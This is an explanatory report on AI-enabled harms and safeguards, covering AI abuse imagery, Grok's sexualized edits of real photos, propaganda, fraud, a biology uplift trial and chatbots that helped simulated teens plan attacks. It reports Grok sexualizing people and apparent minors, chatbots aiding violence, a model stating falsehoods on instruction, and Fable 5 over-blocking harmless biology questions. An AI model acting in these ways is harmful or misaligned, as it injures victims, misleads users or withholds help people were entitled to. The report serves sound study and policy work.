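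The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply, while videos went from almost none to thousands. Part of this may reflect which sites the analysts searched and what the public reported. One offender can make many pictures of the same child, so the counts don't show how many victims there are. They also leave out everything that offenders make but don't share.

AI-generated images made up only 1% of the abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025. Of the AI-generated videos, 65% were in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Analysts can no longer rely on a glossy look to recognise AI images, because many now resemble ordinary, badly lit photographs. If analysts mistake some of these for real photographs, the AI count is too low.

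Much larger American figures have caused confusion because news stories presented them as huge numbers of AI-generated images. Technology companies report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received 485,000 "AI-related" reports in the first half of 2025. About 380,000 of these came from Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning its training data for known images of real victims, and removed what it found before training.

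Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the "AI-related" reports therefore involved no AI-generated abuse images. The reporting form had one checkbox for generative AI, whatever its role. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse images. Amazon gave NCMEC no information about where the files came from, so investigators had nothing to follow up.

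A more recent total, of more than 400,000 AI-linked reports in 2025, is also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) takes it from an index by Childlight, a child safety institute. The index separately lists 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI business, so the total cannot include all of them. In more than 200,000 of the AI-linked reports, NCMEC could not tell what AI had been used for. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims in cases from 2024 and 2025 that involved AI-generated abuse material.

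### Grok's image edits

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, Newswav reports. Users could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly, often as replies to the person whose photograph it had altered.

Two days later, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

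The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and is reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized and judged that 101 of them probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, those counts become about 3 million and about 23,000.

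The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the estimate of 3 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. It also depends on guesses about age, and teenagers' ages are difficult to guess.

The larger figure depends more on the definition of "sexualized." The CCDH counted images showing people in underwear or swimwear, sexual positions, or more explicit content. An image could meet this definition even if the person in it was invented or had asked for the edit. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of nude images or of images made without consent.

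Two other studies found sexualized images on a broadly similar scale. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined a separate set of 20,000 images, mostly from the week before Musk's post. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. The CCDH's 65% is higher at least partly because it also includes men and children.

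The studies agree less about children. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing among those that seemed to show people aged 18 or under. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000, compared with the CCDH's estimate of 23,000. Bouchaud's images were mostly older and the criteria were different, so the lower figure doesn't refute the CCDH's, but the gap shows how uncertain the number is. Even the lower figure is more than the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse images for all of 2025, though many of Grok's images may not have met the legal definition of abuse material.

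On 8 January, X limited image generation on the platform to paying users. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on X to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

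Governments responded within days. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia blocked Grok and India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review the chatbot's technology. Malaysia also blocked Grok for a time. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Both were examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks, a broader question than whether a particular image was illegal.

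Nudification tools existed long before this, but finding one took some effort. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than 43,000 sexualized images on an average day, although most were much milder than the forum's videos. Grok's users needed no special software, and the victim's followers could see the result.

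### Victims and schools

Most of the people in Grok's pictures were probably not famous. Bouchaud's software recognised public figures in only 6% of the images. Many of the apparent minors were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves, which other users then asked Grok to alter.

In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had made and shared fake nude pictures of them. A youth court later gave 15 minors a year's probation. In a 2024 Thorn survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, one in eight said they knew someone who had been the target of fake nudes before turning 18, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. The second figure could be too low, because people who have been targeted may not know about it or may not want to say so.

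Report Remove is a British service that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the images in 268 of the 420 reports were illegal, but the children themselves judged whether the images were fake. The option to mark an image as fake was new in 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children using that option.

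A fake sexual image can lead to further abuse. NCMEC has described cases in which offenders made explicit pictures of children and used them to demand money or real images. The threat can work even if the child knows the picture is fake, because classmates and parents may not.

### What each law can reach

Suppose a pupil uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate, keeps it on a phone, and later posts it on social media. A ban on such tools might have made the app unavailable. A law against making or possessing the picture applies as soon as it exists, but the police can enforce it only if they find out about the picture. A removal law applies only after the picture is online, when other pupils may already have saved it.

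The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, made it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Victims can therefore get a picture removed without suing each person who posted it, but they have to find it first. The Act covers publication and does not ban the tools used to make the images. It defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures. Civil liberties groups also worry that people will use false requests to get lawful material taken down.

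American law on possession depends on whether the child is real. Possessing a sexually explicit picture that has been altered to show an identifiable child is a federal crime. The law is less clear when the child is wholly invented. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, citing a 1969 Supreme Court decision on private possession of obscene material. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

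British law covers more of the stages. It treats a realistic AI-generated child abuse image like a photograph, so possessing one is illegal whether or not the child exists. Sharing fake intimate images of adults without consent was already a crime in England and Wales, and early in 2026, after the Grok episode, the government brought into force an offence of creating them or asking someone else to. The government has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison, and has moved to ban nudification tools.

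The IWF wants Britain to go further and require companies to test their models before release. Testing has been legally risky, because a tester who produces an abuse image may have committed a crime. The government has planned to let designated organisations do such tests, but the plan does not require companies to have their models tested.

The European Union's ban on nudification apps, an amendment to the AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, apply to prohibited uses of AI. The ban is harder to apply to a general image editor than to an app advertised for undressing people, because regulators have to decide whether the editor's safeguards are good enough, and the feature that puts someone in a swimsuit also has innocent uses.

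Like the Act's labelling rules, the ban does not cover purely personal use, so national criminal law would apply to the pupil in the example. The IWF notes that AI-generated child abuse images are legal in some member states, which a proposed directive would change. Another directive, already adopted, gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. A ban on supplying tools also has little effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so in those cases the police still depend on laws against making, possessing and sharing the images.

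## Use of AI for propaganda, fraud and dangerous instructions

People spread propaganda, committed fraud and planned attacks without chatbots before 2022, so researchers have to judge how much danger AI adds by comparing what such people can do with a model to what they could already do without one. So far, AI has mainly lowered the cost of propaganda and fraud, increased their volume and made their language more fluent. With biological weapons, the concern is instead that a model could give people knowledge or skills they lack.

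### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a website in a Russian-linked influence operation that posed as an American news site and used invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. The site had published more than a dozen fictional stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, among ordinary news that made it look genuine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

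Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied their ordinary news almost word for word, largely from the Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 articles the site published before and after the switch. They could date the switch because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one about an article's cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

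Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published unusually little in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline. Faster writing is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because copying an article was already quick. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, which may have sped up selection, and they may have made other changes at the same time.

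AI gave the operators more material to choose from as well. Copying works only if an article already has the right slant, whereas a model can add the slant to a mainstream story or translate a Russian one. To measure variety, Wack and colleagues estimated how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. H is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article covers more of them. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%. This measures the mix of topics within articles, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

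The rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main argument. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. The experiment used only ten articles from each period, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have hidden a modest difference. GPT-3 is also far behind current models. The study did not measure whether the extra articles helped the fictional stories spread.

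### How far real operations reach

AI companies can observe some of these operations because propagandists use their products. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, described five operations and rated them on a six-point scale of how far their content spreads. None scored above 2, the score for operations that post on several platforms without reaching a real audience. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and hackers. It concluded that they were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster.

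Meta saw the same lack of reach in Doppelganger, a large Russian operation that experimented with AI. According to CyberScoop, Meta's analysts had not seen real users do much to spread the operation's fake news outlets on the company's platforms. But companies can report only the operations they catch, and successful ones may be better at hiding.

Lower costs may matter more for who can run an influence operation than for how well it works. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that, according to an investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, generative AI lets many more companies sell influence operations. Anthropic described one such service in spring 2025. Its operators ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients, and used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment, and to write the comments. None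 of the content went viral. Human staff used to make those decisions, so operators could save more than they would by automating the writing alone.

### Spoken falsehoods on request

Voice chatbots can turn a false claim into what sounds like a radio report. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims for NewsGuard (*Risky AI*, 2026). They used the three kinds of prompt from NewsGuard's regular monitor, including a malicious one that asked for a script presenting the claim as true.

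ChatGPT Voice complied with 45% of the malicious requests and Gemini Live with 50%. The article later reverses these figures, but they differ by only one answer out of 20. Across all three types of prompt, ChatGPT repeated false claims in 13 of 60 answers and Gemini in 14. Both chatbots repeated claims from foreign disinformation campaigns most often, ChatGPT in 5 of 15 answers and Gemini in 6. ChatGPT repeated no false health claims, and Gemini did so once.

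Alexa+ declined every time. Amazon credited its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations. Access to good reporting can help a chatbot recognise a false claim, but the chatbot must also be trained or instructed to refuse to write the script. Alexa+ later put many addresses in the wrong congressional district when reporters asked it for voter guides, so its perfect score here does not make it a reliable source. Blachez and colleagues did not test whether Alexa+ also refuses harmless requests for scripts.

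The recordings use the chatbot's own voice, so they add less to a propagandist's abilities than a cloned voice of a real politician would. Refusals also do little to stop an organised group. Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because they can switch to open-weight models that are already good enough for many purposes. Refusals are more useful against people who would not bother to switch.

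### How much fraud involves AI

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than the year before. PPC Land reports that the centre counted complaints mentioning AI separately for the first time, and that there were 22,364 of them out of about a million. Those complaints accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of the losses. The table combines these figures with IC3's totals for each type of crime.

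| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical or customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. AI can improve the email's wording and add a phone call in a cloned voice. Investment scams often depend on weeks of friendly messages, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes criminals using chatbots to hold thousands of these conversations at once. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many such scams by forcing trafficked people to write to victims, so a chatbot mainly lets these groups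 expand what they already do.

The 4.3% probably understates how often criminals use AI. IC3 counts a complaint only if the victim mentions AI, and a victim cannot know whether a chatbot wrote a convincing message. Many don't even know they are being defrauded. When an FBI programme contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% were unaware of the fraud.

But the $893 million could exceed the losses that AI caused. Some of these scams would have succeeded without it, and a victim might mention AI only because the fake investment was in an AI company. Total fraud losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if complaints that mention AI had involved no losses the year before, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

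Other totals do not show how much of the loss is due to AI. The FTC, the American consumer regulator, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, a record. Some victims may report to both the FTC and the FBI, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true losses, including unreported ones, and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures. The federation therefore seems to have scaled both up in the same way, which gives no new evidence about AI's share.

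### A video call with fake colleagues

One of the best-documented cases involves Arup, a British engineering and design company. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with people who appeared to be colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was an imitation, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), and local media said one of them posed as the company's chief financial officer. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office in Britain.

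Arup confirmed that criminals had used fake voices and images to deceive an employee, according to Fortune (2024). The employee was suspicious at first but set the doubt aside. Criminals had impersonated executives by email for years, and a call to head office before the first transfer would have stopped this fraud too. Seeing and hearing colleagues was a check that people reasonably trusted, and AI seems to have made the difference by defeating it.

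The loss was almost as large as the $30 million reported in all American business email complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, so one such case can greatly change an annual total.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Chatbots do well on written tests of biology, which has led to fears that they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet without AI, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

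The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show that AI was useless. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. With the low success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

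Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. A more detailed analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. At the top of that range, a task that 7% of novices could complete without AI would become possible for about 18%, which would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

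The models were less helpful than their test scores suggested, partly because laboratory work depends on manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show how to do something. Novices also could not easily spot the models' mistakes with genetic sequences and materials. People who used the models more did not do significantly better.

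The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, since the researchers provided both. Someone acting alone would have to do both as well. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board, but the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

### Experts and newer models

Experts could gain more from the same models because they know what to ask and can recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues note that in other studies AI has sped up the work of trained researchers. But experts also need less help with basic techniques, so the results for novices are weak evidence of what AI could add to an experienced team.

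Models have improved greatly since the trial. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

These ratings are partly precautionary and do not measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with such weapons. Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, where the benefit was modest at most. This result is some reason to think that a rating can overstate the practical danger, but only another trial could show whether that is still true of the models of late 2026.

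### Questions about planning violence

In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as 13-year-old boys to test whether ten popular chatbots would help someone who had revealed a violent intention, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues.

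On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of their answers and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped in every answer and Meta AI in 97%. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its answers. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of theirs on average. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times.

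Some of the help consisted of maps and addresses that anyone can find with a search engine, so it may have been of little use to an attacker. But the chatbots gave it after the user had shown signs of planning an attack, which is worrying. People would expect a shop assistant who heard the same remarks to stop serving the customer, even if another shop sold the same goods.

Gizmodo describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test's average, like NewsGuard's, counts every chatbot equally, and its 18 scenarios cannot represent everything a troubled teenager might type. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google said the test used an older Gemini model, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. These changes may have helped, but repeating the test would provide stronger evidence than the companies' statements.

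Companies may also learn of a threat before anyone else. OpenAI staff flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, over possible violence, and the company banned it without telling the police. Months later, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, a repost of the CCDH's summary. Unlike the ban, a report to the police could have led someone to intervene. Meta says it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, but it did not say how many of the threats were real.

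## Safeguards around public models and what they catch

Most people who ask a chatbot "Which cleaning products should I never mix, and what happens if I do?" want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to hurt somebody. Developers can't tell from one message which kind of user is asking. They therefore rely on several layers of safeguards, some inside the model and others in the software around it, though determined people can get around every one of them.

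### Training data, refusals and instructions

If a developer removes detailed texts about poisons before training, the model has much less to repeat. Filtering works best on specialist knowledge that appears in few places, and worst on skills that a model can also learn from harmless material.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in autumn 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

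One likely reason is that the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. Hacking also uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The company wanted only to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

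Filtering worked better for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text on dual-use biology (useful for both medicine and weapons) before pretraining. The resulting models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information in a search result.

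Post-training then teaches the model which requests to refuse and when to say it doesn't know. For the question about cleaning products, it should learn to name the dangerous combinations and leave out anything that would help someone produce a gas on purpose. This layer catches openly harmful requests but often misses those whose harmful purpose is hidden. It can also greatly improve replies. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult test conversations about psychosis and mania from 27% to 92%.

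A newer model does not always handle harmful requests better. Anthropic releases its most capable model as Fable, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is limited to approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that Mythos handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. It also abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would score higher on a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

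The system prompt can correct some of these weaknesses without retraining. Anthropic found that Fable 5 had become worse at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own app. In the conspiracy experiments, a single instruction to be truthful cut GPT-4o's ability to promote false theories by about two thirds.

But other companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so their users don't get these protections. An operator can also make a chatbot worse, as xAI did with Grok. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state falsehoods if it judged the harm to be low.

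### Checks on the question and the answer

Many services also run a classifier, a smaller AI system that estimates whether a text is dangerous. It can check a user's request before the main model answers. Developers train it separately, so it can catch requests that the main model would wrongly accept, and they can improve it within weeks. It is more likely to miss a dangerous request that looks like ordinary research.

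*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested a system that checks both questions and answers. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations with Claude. That is only 19 more refusals, so the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

If the question passes, the chatbot may look up a poison centre's page instead of relying on its training data. Retrieval from trusted sources can catch outdated and invented facts. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of voting information in June 2026, only a third of the answers without citations were complete. But the chatbot can still misinterpret a good page or leave out the part that matters.

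A classifier can also check the answer, in case an innocent-looking question has produced a dangerous reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system that reads the question and answer together, because a dangerous answer may seem harmless on its own. To save computing power, a simple program examines the main model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious cases to classifiers that need more of it. The system refused about 0.05% of real traffic in its first week of use.

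These classifiers screen for dangerous information, not mistakes, so they would probably not flag the chatbot's answer if it told a parent that two products were safe to mix when they weren't.

### Monitoring and later corrections

Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations. One question about cleaning products reveals little, but a series of questions about gases, doses and a particular person would be alarming. Monitoring helped OpenAI disrupt the more than 40 networks it had reported by October 2025. It often comes too late to prevent the first harm, and its value depends on how the company responds. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police.

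Monitoring also requires companies to store private conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Finally, developers can correct failures after release. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a technique for bypassing their safeguards. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Such a fix works against a failure already found and reported, but may do nothing against new ones.

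### Refusing too much and too little

Suppose a filter receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The table shows three possible settings. The catch rates are invented, but the rates of wrongly blocked requests in the first two settings match the refusal figures from Anthropic's two papers.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
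| Narrow (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 80 | 20 | 500 |
| Medium (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.38%) | 95 | 5 | 3,800 |
| Broad (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 99 | 1 | 50,000 |

Even at the medium setting, only about 2.4% of blocked requests are harmful, because harmful requests are rare. The broad setting catches four more harmful requests than the medium setting and blocks about 46,000 more harmless ones.

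Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, H is the cost of answering a harmful request and C is the cost of blocking a harmless one, then blocking is the better choice when

p · H > (1 − p) · C

If H is 1,000 times C, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That threshold might be right for help with a biological weapon, but it would be far too strict for a request to write an insulting poem.

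Anthropic made a choice of this kind in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company expected many false alarms but considered the possible misuse catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that all the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but people with biology questions were affected much more. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that one user joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

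In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules are still blocked. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but gave no figure for those it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in blocked requests came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

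Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. Another option is to give trusted users a less restricted model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. This option helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to qualify.

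### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards are part of the service around a model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out the system prompt, classifiers and monitoring, and can ignore later corrections. Refusal training comes with the downloaded model, but further training can undo it, and altered versions that rarely refuse anything circulate online. Filtering the training data is therefore the most durable protection for these models, though it had only a limited effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

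Developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that estimate is right, safeguards on a closed model may keep a new ability from capable misusers for only about half a year.

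However, the largest open models need specialized hardware, so many people use them through hosting services that can add their own filters. Open models also have safety benefits. Nguyen and colleagues could trace how models come to answer or abstain only because they could inspect the models' components.

### What the tests measure

When large developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what they tested and found. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers harmful and harmless requests, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, elections, weapons and hacking. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also brought in outside evaluators.

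A developer that runs its own tests also decides what counts as a worrying result. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that it is unclear what number would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

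Outside audits are more independent but often narrower. The American standards agency NIST tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and scored how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. These results help a government compare rival countries' models, but they don't show how a model responds to a distressed user.

Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 redirected roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index to a weaker model. Testers who used the developer interface got a refusal unless they switched on this fallback. They had to decide whether to measure the model or the product that people use, and they had no access to Mythos 5.

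Many tests grade a chatbot's reply to a single message. Suppose a chatbot gives a distressed user a dangerous reply once in every 200 turns on average. A test with 100 single messages has a 61% chance of finding no dangerous replies, but a user who exchanges 300 messages has a 78% chance of getting at least one. The real risk may also rise during a conversation, and many of the failures Tang and colleagues found came only after the fifth turn.

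Longer tests need someone to play the user, and developers often use another AI for this. But in the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did not behave like real ones. Simulated conversations are also far shorter than the months of daily contact described in some of the lawsuits.

### What researchers cannot see

Researchers outside the companies can't see most real conversations, so they can't measure how often a failure happens or follow what the user does next. They also can't inspect the training text of the leading models, and they rarely learn the classifiers' rules or error rates. A company may change a model or its system prompt during a study without telling them.

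Privacy is a good reason not to publish conversations, but it doesn't justify all of this secrecy. A company could publish its classifiers' error rates without revealing what anyone wrote, or let approved researchers run analyses on its computers and take away only the totals.

### Duties now in force

In the **European Union**, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy since August 2025. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties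 unless they pose a systemic risk.

The **United States** has no general federal law on AI safety, but the government can act without one, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act also protects employees who reveal serious dangers. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

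Other state laws deal with deception. JCOTS's *Snapshot* (2025), a report for Virginia's legislators, notes that Utah requires businesses, in certain circumstances, to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI. It also describes a 2019 California law that bans using a chatbot to mislead people in order to sell something or influence an election.

**China** regulates the answers more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to use lawfully obtained training data. If a model produces illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report the output to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. A national standard calls for models to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer and at most 5% of a set they should. The forbidden subjects include political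 criticism as well as dangerous instructions.

All three places also have narrower rules, such as those on labelling AI images, nudification apps or chatbots for minors.

### Whether the rules should be stricter

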